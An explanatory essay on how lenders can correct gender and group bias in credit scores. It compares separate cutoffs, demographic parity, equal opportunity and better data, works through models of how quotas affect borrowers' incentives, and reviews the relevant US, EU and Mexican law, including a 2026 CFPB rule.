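A lender can correct its approvals without changing the score by using different cutoffs for women and men. In the short-file example, it could lower the women's cutoff to 88.8%, because women with that score repay at 92%. It would then approve the same people as with a corrected score, but any interest rate based on the score would still be too high for women.

It matters whether the lender sets each group's cutoff where loans to that group break even or chooses the cutoffs to equalize approval rates. Hardt and colleagues compared these policies using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected trait. Their hypothetical lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid serious delinquency. It earns the most when each group has its own break-even cutoff.

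| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

A single cutoff reduced the lender's profit by only 0.7%, so a lender that watches only its total profit has little reason to look for errors affecting one group. Equal opportunity reduced profit by 7.2%, because it required loans to people below the break-even point. In the short-file example, equal opportunity raised profit because the additional borrowers were better risks than their scores suggested. A parity rule's effect on profit therefore depends on whether the group it helps is underrated or really is riskier.

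In *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* (2022), Meursault, Moulton and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia tested cutoffs that varied by neighbourhood income. They used income rather than sex because they based their groups on the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 American law that encourages banks to serve neglected areas. With a single cutoff, an XGBoost model accepted 91% of creditworthy people in richer areas and 85% in low- and moderate-income areas. Lowering the cutoff in the poorer areas closed the gap and reduced simulated profit by about 0.6%, assuming that one default cancels the gain from four good loans.

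More people in the poorer areas then received loans they could repay (68.2% of residents, up from 58.6%), but more also received loans they would default on (4.1%, up from 2.3%). These figures seem inconsistent with the reported loss. Even if each default counts four times as much as a good loan, the 9.6-point rise in good loans outweighs the 1.8-point rise in defaults, so profit should have risen. The figures may come from different samples, or one of them may be wrong.

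Meursault and colleagues also found that a better model can offset the profit lost to a fairness rule. XGBoost with separate cutoffs earned slightly more than an older model, logistic regression, with a single cutoff. A lender that upgrades its model and changes its cutoffs at the same time could therefore become fairer and more profitable.

### How much accuracy do constraints cost?

Recent studies mostly find that narrowing gaps in approval reduces accuracy only slightly. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe and defined the disadvantaged group by ethnicity and social background, not gender. Under a standard model that did not use these traits, that group's approval rate was 67% of the rate for other applicants. A neural network was more accurate but lowered the ratio to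 58%.

Reweighing the training data so that group and repayment were no longer linked raised the ratio to 85% and lowered AUC by 1.1 points. Another method, which trains the model against a second one that predicts each applicant's group, reached 84% with an AUC of 0.765, still higher than the standard model's 0.734.

*Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) reports a similar loss of accuracy outside lending. Its method reduced the demographic parity gap to nearly zero and lowered accuracy by about 1% on standard test data.

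These are drawbacks of equalizing decisions. Correcting a score may have none, since it gives the model information instead of restricting it. When Coots and colleagues added gender and race to their model, it became very slightly better at ranking borrowers.

The measured drop in accuracy also depends on what researchers count as the truth. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), which covers eight fields including loans from LendingClub, calculates the drop by subtracting the constrained model's accuracy from the original model's. If the records are biased, this calculation can make a correction look like a drop in accuracy. In Blum and Stangl's setting, the constrained model makes more errors on the recorded data because it is right about the women whose repayments are missing.

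The same study follows a common convention that a gap in approval rates of less than 10 percentage points is broadly acceptable. Correcting the error on the American platform would change approval rates by less than two points, so the error could easily go unnoticed under that convention.

### Better information instead of a lower cutoff

*Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Lazar Reich, 2021) proposes "affirmative information" as an alternative to affirmative action. A lender would collect more data about members of a disadvantaged group to recognize those who will repay, rather than lower the group's cutoff.

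She illustrates the problem with an American household survey. A model used people's assets, debts and income, but not their education, to predict whether they would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. Among people who did pay, those with no more than a high school education were still less likely to pass at every cutoff than those with more education.

Uncertainty causes this because it pulls each estimate towards an average, and the less educated group's average is lower. Lazar Reich proved that a lender has only two ways to approve creditworthy people from the riskier group as often as those from the safer group. It can give the riskier group a larger share of approvals than its share of creditworthy applicants, or it can predict that group's repayment more accurately. Removing data usually does neither, and can make the problem worse by adding uncertainty.

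Her model assumes that the lender's data fully explain the difference between the groups, so the score is already calibrated for both. Women's scores are too low because that assumption fails, but better data can help here too. In the earlier version of the short-file example that included rent records, a gender-blind lender approved 88 women and 76 men.

| Information | Creditworthy women approved | Creditworthy men approved | Profit |
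|---|---|---|---|
| File length | 41% | 63% | 50 |
| File length and gender | 100% | 63% | 62 |
| File length and rent | 90% | 80% | 88 |

Using rent records brings the lender closer to equal opportunity than using gender does, and it earns the lender more money. The lender needs these records only for the 100 people with short files. Even if the lender could use gender, collecting rent records would still be worthwhile if each one cost less than about a quarter of the profit on a repaid loan.

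A lender may not know which records would explain the difference between women and men, and some applicants have no rent to report. Hardt and colleagues argue that equalized odds helps here because it makes poor predictions expensive for the lender, which gives the lender a reason to look for better data.

Lenders may also need data on more women. *Mindsets and Management* (2025) describes a lender in East Africa that assessed customers through a smartphone app, then began offering the assessment on basic phones too, partly to reach more women. This change should help the lender learn about women it previously missed, but it will not correct a gender-blind score if women still repay better than men with the same recorded features.

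### Data that a blind model cannot use

With a parity rule, the lender also sees how the additional women repay, but that data is misleading in a gender-blind model. Suppose the lender in the short-file example starts with 100 past loans to people with short files, 88.8% of which were repaid. Under demographic parity, it then lends to 20 women with short files in each round, and they repay at a rate of 92%.

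The new repayments raise the blind score for everyone with a short file, to 89.3% after one round and 90% after three. At 90%, the lender approves everyone with a short file, including the men, who repay at only 84%. A gender-aware model trained on the same loans would keep the women's score at about 92% and the men's at 84%.

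## Do the constraints still work once borrowers and lenders adapt?

Equal opportunity can work better over time than it does at first, and demographic parity can work worse, because both rules change what applicants gain by becoming reliable. Calibration does not end the trap Arrow described, because the scores in that trap are already accurate. Most of these results come from models of groups that repay less often because lenders expect little of them. Women on the American platform repaid better than their scores predicted, so some of these risks are smaller for them.

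### How a quota can entrench a low expectation

Coate and Loury studied a quota that makes employers give the better job to the same share of each group. The equivalent in lending is demographic parity.

In the earlier example with good, unclear and bad signals, 70% of men and 40% of women invest in becoming reliable. Those who invest always repay, and the others always default. The lender gains 1 on a repaid loan and loses 2 on a default. It approves 79% of men and 16% of women. Suppose a new rule requires the lender to approve 79% of women too.

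Out of 100 women, 16 have good signals and 42 have unclear ones. If the lender approves all 58, it still needs to make 21 more loans, so it chooses 21 of the 42 women with bad signals at random. A woman with a bad signal therefore has a 50% chance of a loan.

A woman who invests is now certain to get a loan, while one who doesn't has a 65% chance. Investing raises a woman's chances by 35 percentage points, compared with 40 under the old strict rule, so only 35% of women invest in the next round.

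The same reasoning gives the share in every later round. The lender refuses 21% of women, and all of them are women who did not invest. If a share π of women invest, each of the others has a 0.21/(1 − π) chance of refusal, and investing removes that risk. Because the costs of investing are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share who invest equals the gain from investing:

next share = 0.21 / (1 − current share)

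The share falls from 40% to 35%, then 32%, and settles at 30%. It would also stay at 70%, the men's level, but only if it started exactly there. From 69%, it would drop to 68% and keep falling to 30%.

Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium. The lender thinks women are less reliable, so it lowers its standard for them to meet the quota, which gives them less reason to become reliable. The quota also has to be permanent, because if the government lifted it, the lender would go back to refusing women with unclear signals.

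### When a quota works

The trap exists because two different standards can lead to the same approval rate. The table shows the example's results if the lender accepts all applicants with good or unclear signals and some with bad ones.

| Bad signals accepted | Women who invest | Women approved |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 79% |
| 29% | 50% | 75% |
| 57% | 30% | 79% |

Accepting a few bad signals lowers the approval rate at first, because so many women stop investing. Coate and Loury proved that a quota is certain to remove the stereotype if a looser standard always raises the share approved. They suggest, as a rough guide, that it does when signals are fairly uninformative, or when investing is not worthwhile for the average person even with the strongest incentives. Neither condition holds in the example.

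The example also assumes that the lender meets the quota by approving more women, but it could instead approve fewer men. Refusing a man with an unclear signal costs the lender 0.47 on average, while approving a woman with a bad signal costs it 2. In this example, the lender will approve more women only if men make up more than 81% of applicants, because it then needs few extra loans to women to meet the quota.

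If women and men apply in equal numbers, the lender at first approves 58% of each. It accepts every woman with a good or unclear signal and refuses some men with unclear ones. Women now have as much reason to invest as men had before, so 70% of them do. The share of men who invest falls to about 58% and then recovers, so both sexes end up at 70%. A patronizing equilibrium is therefore more plausible at a lender with few female applicants than on the American platform, which had many.

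Even there, a gradual quota could avoid the problem. With a first target of 58%, the lender would accept women with unclear signals but none with bad ones. Investment would rise to 70%, and women's approval rate would reach 79% without a further rule. Fang and Moro report that another paper by Coate and Loury, in which employers are also prejudiced, reaches a similar conclusion. Gradually rising targets may remove disparities more reliably than requiring equal representation immediately.

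The model also assumes that a loan is worth as much to someone who defaults as to someone who repays. That is reasonable for a promotion but not for a loan, since a default damages the borrower's credit record. If a loan is worth only half as much to a borrower who defaults, 85% of men invest, and a rule requiring equal approval rates raises the share of women who invest from 40% to 65%. The government could then lift the rule and women's share would still rise to 85%, because the lender willingly accepts applicants with unclear signals from any group in which more than half invest. Coate and Loury recognized that even a patronizing quota might improve employers' beliefs enough for equality to follow once it ended.

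Later theories differ on how serious the problem is. *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* (2022) finds that a quota creates no new patronizing equilibrium in its model. Gu and Norman (2020), in *A Search Model of Statistical Discrimination*, find that affirmative action removes unequal outcomes without distorting incentives. But Fang and Moro describe work by Moro and Norman in which wages can adjust and a quota can hurt the workers it was meant to help. A lender under a quota might similarly charge women more to cover its expected losses.

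Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008) tested Coate and Loury's predictions in a laboratory experiment. Participants readily produced most features of the outcome in which a quota removes the stereotype, but their behaviour diverged from the theory in sessions where it predicted a patronizing equilibrium. This is some reason to think the patronizing outcome is less likely than the theory implies, although a laboratory game omits the years it takes to build a credit record.

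### Equal opportunity preserves the reward

Equal opportunity has a different effect in the same example. The lender approves every man who invested, because all of them have good or unclear signals. If it keeps the men's terms unchanged, it must also approve every woman who invested. It therefore accepts women with unclear signals but rejects those with bad ones, since no woman who invested has a bad signal. Women then face the same rule as men, and 70% of them invest.

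In the first round, only 57% of women with unclear signals repay, so the lender loses about 0.29 on each of these loans. Once 70% of women invest, 82% of those with unclear signals repay, and the lender earns about 0.47 on each loan. The table compares the results after behaviour has settled.

| Per 100 women | No constraint | Quota | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | 40 | 30 | 70 |
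| Receive a loan | 16 | 79 | 79 |
| Repay | 16 | 30 | 70 |
| Lender's profit | 16 | −68 | 52 |

The quota column assumes that men are more than 81% of applicants. Equal opportunity depends less on the ratio of men to women. As long as women are less than two-thirds of applicants, the lender would rather accept women with unclear signals than refuse men with them. If women were a larger share, it would refuse applicants of both sexes with unclear signals, and men would fall into the trap too.

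The result also depends on the signals, because equal opportunity preserves incentives most reliably when they are equally informative about women and men. If 5% of the women who invested had bad signals and none of the men did, the lender could match the men's 100% approval rate only by accepting every woman, and women would then gain nothing by investing. A lender free to change the men's terms would probably refuse a few men with unclear signals instead.

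Equal opportunity would be harder for a regulator to enforce than a quota, because the regulator can count approvals but cannot see which refused applicants would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) simulated lending under this limitation. Algorithms designed to be fair using only observed repayments behaved like an ordinary profit-seeking algorithm and did not correct unfairness in the whole population. The paper's method was as fair as a system given data on whether every applicant would repay.

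Simulations also suggest that equal opportunity need not cost a lender much in the long run. In *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), approving the creditworthy members of two groups at similar rates was close to what a profit-maximizing lender would do anyway. One learned policy that was required to equalize the groups' outcomes opened a gap instead, by lending too little to one group. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) proves that the cost of fairness can vanish under policies that invest in people. The lender in the example makes this kind of investment, giving up 12 per 100 women in the first round and earning 36 more in each later one.

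### Loans that leave borrowers worse off

More loans do not always help the people who receive them. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examines how fairness constraints change a disadvantaged group's average credit score when repaying raises a borrower's score and defaulting lowers it.

Suppose repaying adds 40 points and defaulting takes away 60. If *p* is the chance of repayment, the expected change in the borrower's score is

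40*p* − 60(1 − *p*)

This is positive if *p* is above 60%. The lender in the example wants at least a 67% chance of repayment, so without a fairness constraint it makes no loan that is expected to lower a borrower's score. Liu, Dean and colleagues proved that the same holds for any profit-maximizing lender whose break-even point is higher than the borrower's. They consider that the usual case, because a lender loses the principal in a default but earns only interest on a repaid loan.

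A constraint can push lending past the borrower's break-even point. As a lender approves more of a group, the gain in the group's average score first grows, then shrinks, and may become a loss. In the example, if refused women's scores are counted as unchanged, women's average score rises by 6.4 points per round with no constraint and by 22.6 under equal opportunity, but falls by 17.4 under the settled quota. Women receive 79 loans per 100 applicants under both constraints, but 49 of those borrowers default under the quota, compared with 9 under equal opportunity.

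These figures include the changes in women's behaviour. Liu, Dean and colleagues studied a single round of lending without such changes and also found that either constraint can help or harm. Harm is most likely when the disadvantaged group is small, because the lender then loses less money by lending too much to that group than by changing how it treats everyone else. The patronizing equilibrium arises for the same reason.

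Equal opportunity is sometimes safer than demographic parity because it requires fewer loans, but it can also lead to too few. Suppose a lender approves a smaller share of women than of men overall, but a larger share of the women who would repay than of the men who would. Equal opportunity can then lead the lender to approve even fewer women, whereas demographic parity would not.

Both constraints do more good when the lender underestimates the disadvantaged group. Such a lender starts out lending too little, so it can lend more before the loans start to do harm. This applies to underrated women. In the earlier short-file example, 92% of the extra women approved under demographic parity repay, and with the numbers above they gain an average of 32 points each. The case for a parity rule weakens once the lender corrects the score.

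Liu, Dean and colleagues suggest a more direct goal of raising the disadvantaged group's average score as much as possible without costing the lender more than a fixed amount of profit. The lender would make some unprofitable loans, but would stop before lending to people it expected a loan to harm. It would need a good estimate of how loans affect borrowers, as well as of who will repay.

The mix of applicants can also change. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which lenders' policies gradually changed demand for loans and the kinds of people who applied. In that study, constraints designed for a fixed pool of applicants had unintended effects on who gained and who lost.

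### Temporary constraints

In the example, the equal opportunity rule has to last only until more than half of women invest, but a small lender cannot bring that about alone.

A dominant lender might not need the rule. *Learning In Reverse Causal Strategic Environments With Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (2024) adapts Coate and Loury's model to compare an employer that only reacts to the current workforce with one that anticipates how workers will respond to its hiring policy. Under some assumptions, the employer that anticipates workers' responses has both the power and the motive to move the market towards equality, while the one that only reacts may leave the groups unequal. A lender with most of the market could likewise accept the first-round loss on women with unclear signals, because it would soon earn the money back.

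In *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, Hu and Chen (2017) proved that a parity rule applied at the start of people's careers can bring lasting equality. Workers in their model first enter a temporary job market, where firms must hire the same share of each group. They then move to a permanent market, where firms choose people by their past performance. As more members of a group do well, its reputation improves, which makes it easier for the next generation to invest in education. The groups eventually perform equally well, and firms hire equal shares of each without the rule.

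Firms in this model can see how much each worker has invested, so nobody gets a skilled job without investing. A firm may require less investment from workers in a disadvantaged group, but they still have to invest that smaller amount. The lender in the quota example, by contrast, must approve women who have not invested at all.

Hu and Chen also assume that the groups have equal ability and that a worse group reputation makes it harder for members to meet a common standard. The second assumption is why ignoring group membership does not produce equality in their model, although it does in the lending example with equal numbers of women and men. In lending, it is less clear that one woman's repayments make it easier for other women to become reliable borrowers.

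A lender could still copy the two stages by applying parity only to small first loans and basing later credit on how borrowers repaid them. This would limit the lender's losses and let it learn how women it used to refuse repay.

Coate and Loury prefer temporarily subsidizing disadvantaged workers who get the better job. In the lending example, paying each approved woman slightly more than a quarter of the loan's value would persuade more than half of women to invest. The lender would begin accepting unclear signals, and the government could then phase out the payment. But if lenders refused every woman, the payment would change nothing, because no woman would expect to receive it. Coate and Loury think a quota may be the only way to make progress in that case.

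Subsidising the lender is riskier. A subsidy of between 0.29 and 2 per loan would make it accept women with unclear signals but not those with bad ones. Above 2, the lender would profit from approving every woman, so women would have no reason to invest. The subsidies discussed earlier, which help a lender discover that it was mistaken about a group, do not carry this risk as long as the group's behaviour stays the same.

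### Separate models and changing behaviour

Using gender to correct a score can also change people's incentives. Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, extended Coate and Loury's model to decision-makers who observe many features and to groups whose features differ. If *w* is the value of a loan, *t* the approval rate among people who invest and *f* the rate among people who don't, then

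gain from investing = *w*(*t* − *f*)

If the lender can tell perfectly who has invested, *t* is 1 and *f* is 0. Everyone whose cost is below *w* then invests, and a separate rule for each group works well. When the lender's information is imperfect, separate rules can hold back a group in which few people currently invest, because the most profitable rule for that group alone may discourage investment more than a shared rule would.

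In the lending example with equal numbers of women and men, ignoring gender ends the trap, while a gender-aware model preserves it even though it passes the calibration test throughout.

This danger is smaller for women who repay better than men with the same features, because a gender-aware model raises their scores. It is greater for people whose scores such a model lowers, such as men with short credit files or, in the European car-loan data, women with three or more children. If these borrowers could become more reliable but would rarely benefit from it, accurate scores might discourage them from trying. Liu, Wilson and colleagues found that subsidizing the cost of investing raises the share of a disadvantaged group that invests, even when lenders cannot judge its members accurately.

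Equalized odds protects incentives because it makes *t* and *f* the same for women and men, so by the formula both gain equally from investing. In the example, the lender would have to approve all the women who invest and 30% of the others, as it does for men. The quota fails because it raises *f* for women to 70%. But even equal incentives may not produce equal behaviour if one group finds it harder to become reliable. *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (2020) cites earlier work in which many common fairness constraints could help or harm in the long term, depending on how decisions change the people they affect.

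A score can also become inaccurate when borrowers change. After equal opportunity takes effect in the example, the repayment rate of women with unclear signals rises from 57% to 82%. A gender-aware model trained on the earlier loans would underrate them by 25 percentage points until the lender retrained it. An outdated model is therefore another possible reason why women repay more often than their scores predict. It does not explain the error Coots and colleagues found with their reconstructed model, because they trained and tested that model on loans from the same year.

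### Fair ratings and unequal attention

A fair rating may not be enough if the people who use it can also see which group someone belongs to. In *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets*, Che, Kim and Zhong (2019) model an online market where buyers choose sellers by their ratings. Each seller is good or bad at the job and occasionally switches from one to the other. The platform treats every group alike, and each trade gives it a chance to correct an outdated rating.

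Among sellers with a good rating, the share who really are good is

1 − δ/(2δ + *c*)

where δ is how often sellers change and *c* is how often the platform would correct a wrong rating. Suppose δ is 0.1 a year. If buyers often trade with well-rated men, *c* might be 0.8 for them, and 90% of these men are good. If buyers trade less with well-rated women, *c* might be 0.2, and only 75% of these women are good. Buyers then have a reason to keep choosing men, although the two groups started out identical and the platform never treated them differently.

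This feedback does not occur among sellers with bad ratings. If buyers pay more attention to badly rated men, the platform finds the good sellers among them and raises their ratings. The men who still have bad ratings are then worse on average, so buyers lose interest in them. Che and colleagues found that unequal outcomes among well-rated sellers can arise when buyers find sellers easily and the platform corrects ratings at a moderate speed. Discrimination can therefore begin when a market becomes faster or better informed.

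Something similar could happen in lending if men borrowed more often than women, so that men's scores were more up to date. Women with good scores would then default more often than men with the same scores, but the lenders' records mostly show the reverse. The feedback also requires lenders to treat women and men with equal scores differently, which a lender cannot do if it automatically applies one cutoff to a gender-blind score. The feedback is more likely on a peer-to-peer platform where individual investors see both a borrower's rating and her name. Che and colleagues suggest that a platform should either prevent its users from interpreting ratings differently by group or design the ratings to offset those differences.

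## Which corrections does the law allow?

In the United States and the European Union, a lender generally cannot correct women's scores by adding gender to its model, training separate models for women and men, or setting separate cutoffs. It can use gender to check its scores, and it can collect better data on everyone. Mexico lets lenders use gender in scoring.

| Correction | United States | European Union |
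|---|---|---|
| Gender in the model, separate models or separate cutoffs | Illegal | Illegal |
| Gender used only in training | Unclear | Unclear |
| Gender used only in an audit | Legal, but lenders can rarely ask for it | Legal under data protection rules |
| A less unequal gender-blind model | Legal, unless it relies on deliberate proxies | Legal and sometimes required |
| Trial loans open to everyone | Legal | Legal |
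| Trial loans for women only | Illegal for for-profit lenders since July 2026 | Legal only with a special justification |

### Why American lenders cannot use gender

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and added race, age and other traits two years later. Regulation B contains the detailed rules, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, has been in charge of it since 2011.

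The official commentary, as amended by the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), lets a statistically sound scoring model use an applicant's age, as long as it does not count old age against anyone. The model may not use any other protected trait, so a lender cannot add gender even if that would make its scores more accurate.

Using separate models or cutoffs for women and men breaks the same rule, because a woman and a man with identical files would get different scores or decisions. Guessing each applicant's gender from their name and using the guess in the score also breaks it, although this method worked well in the simulations by Kelley and colleagues.

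It is less clear whether a lender may use gender only in training. If a lender gives women's past loans more weight when it builds a gender-blind model, the finished model still gives identical files the same score. But the commentary forbids neutral criteria that work as proxies for a protected trait if the lender designed them to help or hurt people with that trait. A court could apply this rule to a model whose training data the lender reweighted to raise women's scores.

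Under the same wording, the lender's reason for choosing a variable matters. In the earlier short-file example, the lender may add rent records because they predict repayment, even though this helps women more than men, but it may not add occupation as a way to identify women.

### Disparate impact and the 2026 rule

Until 2026, Regulation B also covered disparate impact. A neutral practice that disproportionately hurt women could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need and no less unequal practice could reasonably meet that need as well.

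The short-file lender shows how this worked. It approves 40% of women and 60% of men, so its policy has an unequal effect. The lender could reply that people with short files repay less often. A woman it refused could then propose using rent records, which would let the lender approve 88% of women and 76% of men and earn more. She could not propose a gender-aware model, because that would be disparate treatment.

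In November 2025, the CFPB proposed removing this test. It adopted the proposal unchanged on 22 April 2026, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the rule takes effect on 21 July 2026. Another firm's summary, Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), calls the rule the most significant change since the regulation began.

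The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the credit law, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" sex and other traits. The CFPB reads this as a ban on intentional discrimination only. The law lacks the kind of phrase that the Supreme Court relied on heavily in 2015, when it held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. That phrase, about making housing "otherwise" unavailable, refers to results rather than motives.

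Opponents replied that Congress intended the broader meaning. A Senate report from 1976 states that courts and agencies may look at the effects of a lender's practices, and it cites the Supreme Court case that established disparate impact in employment. The CFPB answered that a committee report cannot supply what the statute's text leaves out.

The CFPB also argues that fear of disparate-impact claims pushes lenders to consider sex and race when they design their policies, which the law was meant to prevent. Consumer groups argue that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decisions. Both arguments have some force for credit scores, because a lender can find out that its model underrates women only by looking at women separately, and the model can make this error without anyone at the lender intending it.

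The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit law covers disparate impact. The CFPB counts two federal appeals courts that have held, with little discussion, that it does, and two others that have assumed so without deciding. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's new reading of the law.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the second in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, which Rouzer (2026) wrote for the legal group that represents them. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry (2026) in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate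 impact*.

Lenders may still face such claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under some state laws. If the plaintiffs win, such claims could return under the credit law too, but the ban on putting gender in a score would remain.

Even the old test could fail to detect the error in women's scores, because it was a test for unequal results. If half the women and half the men in the example had short files, the lender would approve 50% of each group. Comparing approval rates would show no disparate impact, although the score would still underrate the women with short files.

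### Checking scores by gender

Outside mortgage lending, American lenders generally cannot ask applicants their sex. One exception is a self-test, which a lender runs to check whether it is complying with the law. Even then, the lender may not use an applicant's sex to judge her creditworthiness.

Regulators and applicants cannot use the results of a privileged self-test against the lender in court. But this privilege does not cover an analysis of existing loan files, which a calibration test requires. A lender that finds an error this way creates evidence that others could use against it.

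A lender can also infer gender from first names, as the American platform did for the audit by Coots and colleagues. Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may still use such estimates to check their compliance. The CFPB declined because it considered the guidance too detailed for a regulation. It did not prohibit the practice, but cautious lenders may be unsure whether it is allowed.

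Regulation B already describes something close to a calibration test. A lender whose scoring model uses age must check regularly that the model still predicts risk, and the commentary suggests comparing delinquency rates across score bands, but only for borrowers as a whole. This check would miss the error in the earlier example, where women and men all score 90% but 94% of the women and 86% of the men repay.

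Lenders will soon report more data on gender in small-business lending, but not the data this test needs. A 2010 law requires them to report on applications from small firms, including those owned by women. The CFPB revised the reporting rule in May 2026, with compliance required from 1 January 2028. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the revision dropped loan prices and reasons for refusal from the required data. Auditors need prices to compare women and men at the same interest rate, as Coots and colleagues did when they could not obtain the score. The reports also leave out repayment.

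### Lending programmes for women

Until July 2026, American banks could set up special-purpose credit programmes for women who probably would not get a loan otherwise, or would get one only on worse terms. The women with short files in the example fit that description.

The new rule bars for-profit lenders from basing eligibility for these programmes on sex, race, colour or national origin. It also covers programmes that a for-profit lender joins but does not run. Nonprofit lenders may still run programmes for their members or for an economically disadvantaged group. Programmes that a law expressly authorizes for a disadvantaged group also remain legal.

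Regulators have also stopped encouraging these programmes. The CFPB revoked its guidance on them in June, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026). In August, seven federal agencies rescinded a 2022 statement encouraging lenders to offer them, according to Volkova's *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* (2026).

The CFPB considers a programme reserved for women unnecessary because lenders can no longer lawfully refuse credit on the basis of sex, and because it found no market where women could not get credit because of their sex. This overlooks women whom a lender refuses because it cannot take their sex into account. The short-file lender breaks no rule when it turns away 60 women who would repay often enough to be profitable.

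The CFPB suggests reaching such people by basing programmes on whatever neutral factor keeps them from getting credit. Its commentary gives credit inexperience as an example. The table compares three programmes for the people with short files, with profit measured in multiples of what one repaid loan earns.

| Programme for people with short files | Women | Men | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women only | 60 | 0 | 12 |
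| Everyone | 60 | 40 | −12 |
| Everyone who always pays rent on time | 48 | 16 | 38 |

Opening the programme to everyone turns a profit into a loss, because men with short files repay at only 84%. Choosing people by their rent payments is lawful and earns more than a women-only programme, although 12 women miss out. But the lender has to find a variable as informative as rent.

Trial lending could help a lender find records that predict repayment. The lender may approve a random sample of refused applicants of both sexes and see who repays. It may not limit the random loans to women, as the Dominican trial did, or use any difference it finds between women and men in the score.

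### The European Union

Directive 2004/113 requires EU countries to prohibit sex discrimination in goods and services offered to the public, including loans. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another because of sex. Indirect discrimination, which is close to disparate impact, means using a neutral practice that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

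The directive originally let countries make an exception for insurers, who could then charge women and men different prices if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in risk. A Belgian consumer group, Test-Achats, challenged the exception, and in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled it invalid from 21 December 2012. The court reasoned that an exception with no end date contradicted the directive's goal of equal treatment.

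Advocate General Juliane Kokott, the court's adviser in the case, argued more broadly that differences in risk between the sexes are often only statistical and come from habits and circumstances that an insurer finds harder to measure. The same could be true of repayment, as the rent example shows.

The ruling concerns only insurance, but credit never had an exception like the one the court removed, so the general ban on direct discrimination already applied to lenders. A European lender that used gender could not defend itself merely by showing that its scores were accurate.

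In Finland in 2015, a credit company refused to finance a man's online purchase, although he had no record of missed payments. Its scoring system gave points for sex, age, first language and place of residence, and men received fewer points than women. The company did not look into his income or finances. In 2018, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal found that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman, or if his first language had been Swedish instead of Finnish. The tribunal prohibited the practice and backed the order with a conditional fine of €100,000.

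The company could have replied, as Aigner and Cain did to Thurow, that every score compares an applicant with some group. Finnish law allows some such comparisons but forbids those based on certain traits, even if the group averages are accurate.

The EU's AI Act leaves this ban in place and adds duties. It classes systems that score people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their developers must examine training data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent those biases. Lenders must assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights and arrange for human oversight. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

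The Act also lets developers, under strict conditions, use especially sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. Sex is not in that category, so ordinary data protection rules govern its use. A European lender can therefore test its scores by gender more easily than most American lenders can. If the lender finds that its scores underrate women, it still has to look for a correction that treats women and men with identical files the same.

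### Mexico

Mexican lenders are allowed to use gender in credit scoring, so Chioda and colleagues could study separate models for women and men that lenders there could actually use. Since 2021, Mexican regulators have also taken gender into account when setting the reserves banks must hold against bad loans.

A bank calculates these reserves from the probability of default, the share of the loan it would lose and the amount owed. The 2021 rule lowers the probability for women, by 4% for personal loans. Suppose a woman owes $1,000 and has a 10% chance of default, and the bank would lose 75% of what she owes if she defaulted. Her probability falls to 9.6%, and the reserve falls from $75 to $72.

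This makes lending to women slightly cheaper without changing anyone's credit score. The bank may lend to more women or keep the saving. The reduction is the same for every woman with that type of loan, so it is as crude as AB Bank Zambia's bonus points.

### Should the law allow gender in scores?

Higgins, who worked on the Dominican study, told MIT Technology Review in 2019 that American law should change. He argued that research on algorithms supports using traits such as gender and race. He added that banks without this information cannot check their models for bias, so errors emerge only when customers complain on Twitter.

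Andrew Selbst, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, urged caution in the same article. He feared that a change would let bad actors put race and gender into their models and discriminate in ways that are very hard to police. He also worried about harm to nonbinary and transgender people.

Selbst's first concern is serious because a ban on an input is easy to enforce. An inspector only has to check which variables a model uses. If the law allowed lenders to use gender as long as they used it accurately, the inspector would have to show that a particular use was inaccurate, and detecting a one-point error reliably takes roughly 15,000 loans to each sex. A small lender could underrate women on purpose for years before it had made enough loans for an inspector to prove it.

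The argument against using gender in decisions does not rule out collecting it for audits. Letting lenders or regulators record gender separately from the scoring model could address Higgins's point about safety checks. Such a rule would reveal the error at more lenders but would not correct it.

The short-file example illustrates the concern about transgender people. If someone changed their recorded gender from female to male and their finances stayed the same, their score would fall from 92% to 84%, and the lender's break-even interest rate would rise from 14.1% to 25%.

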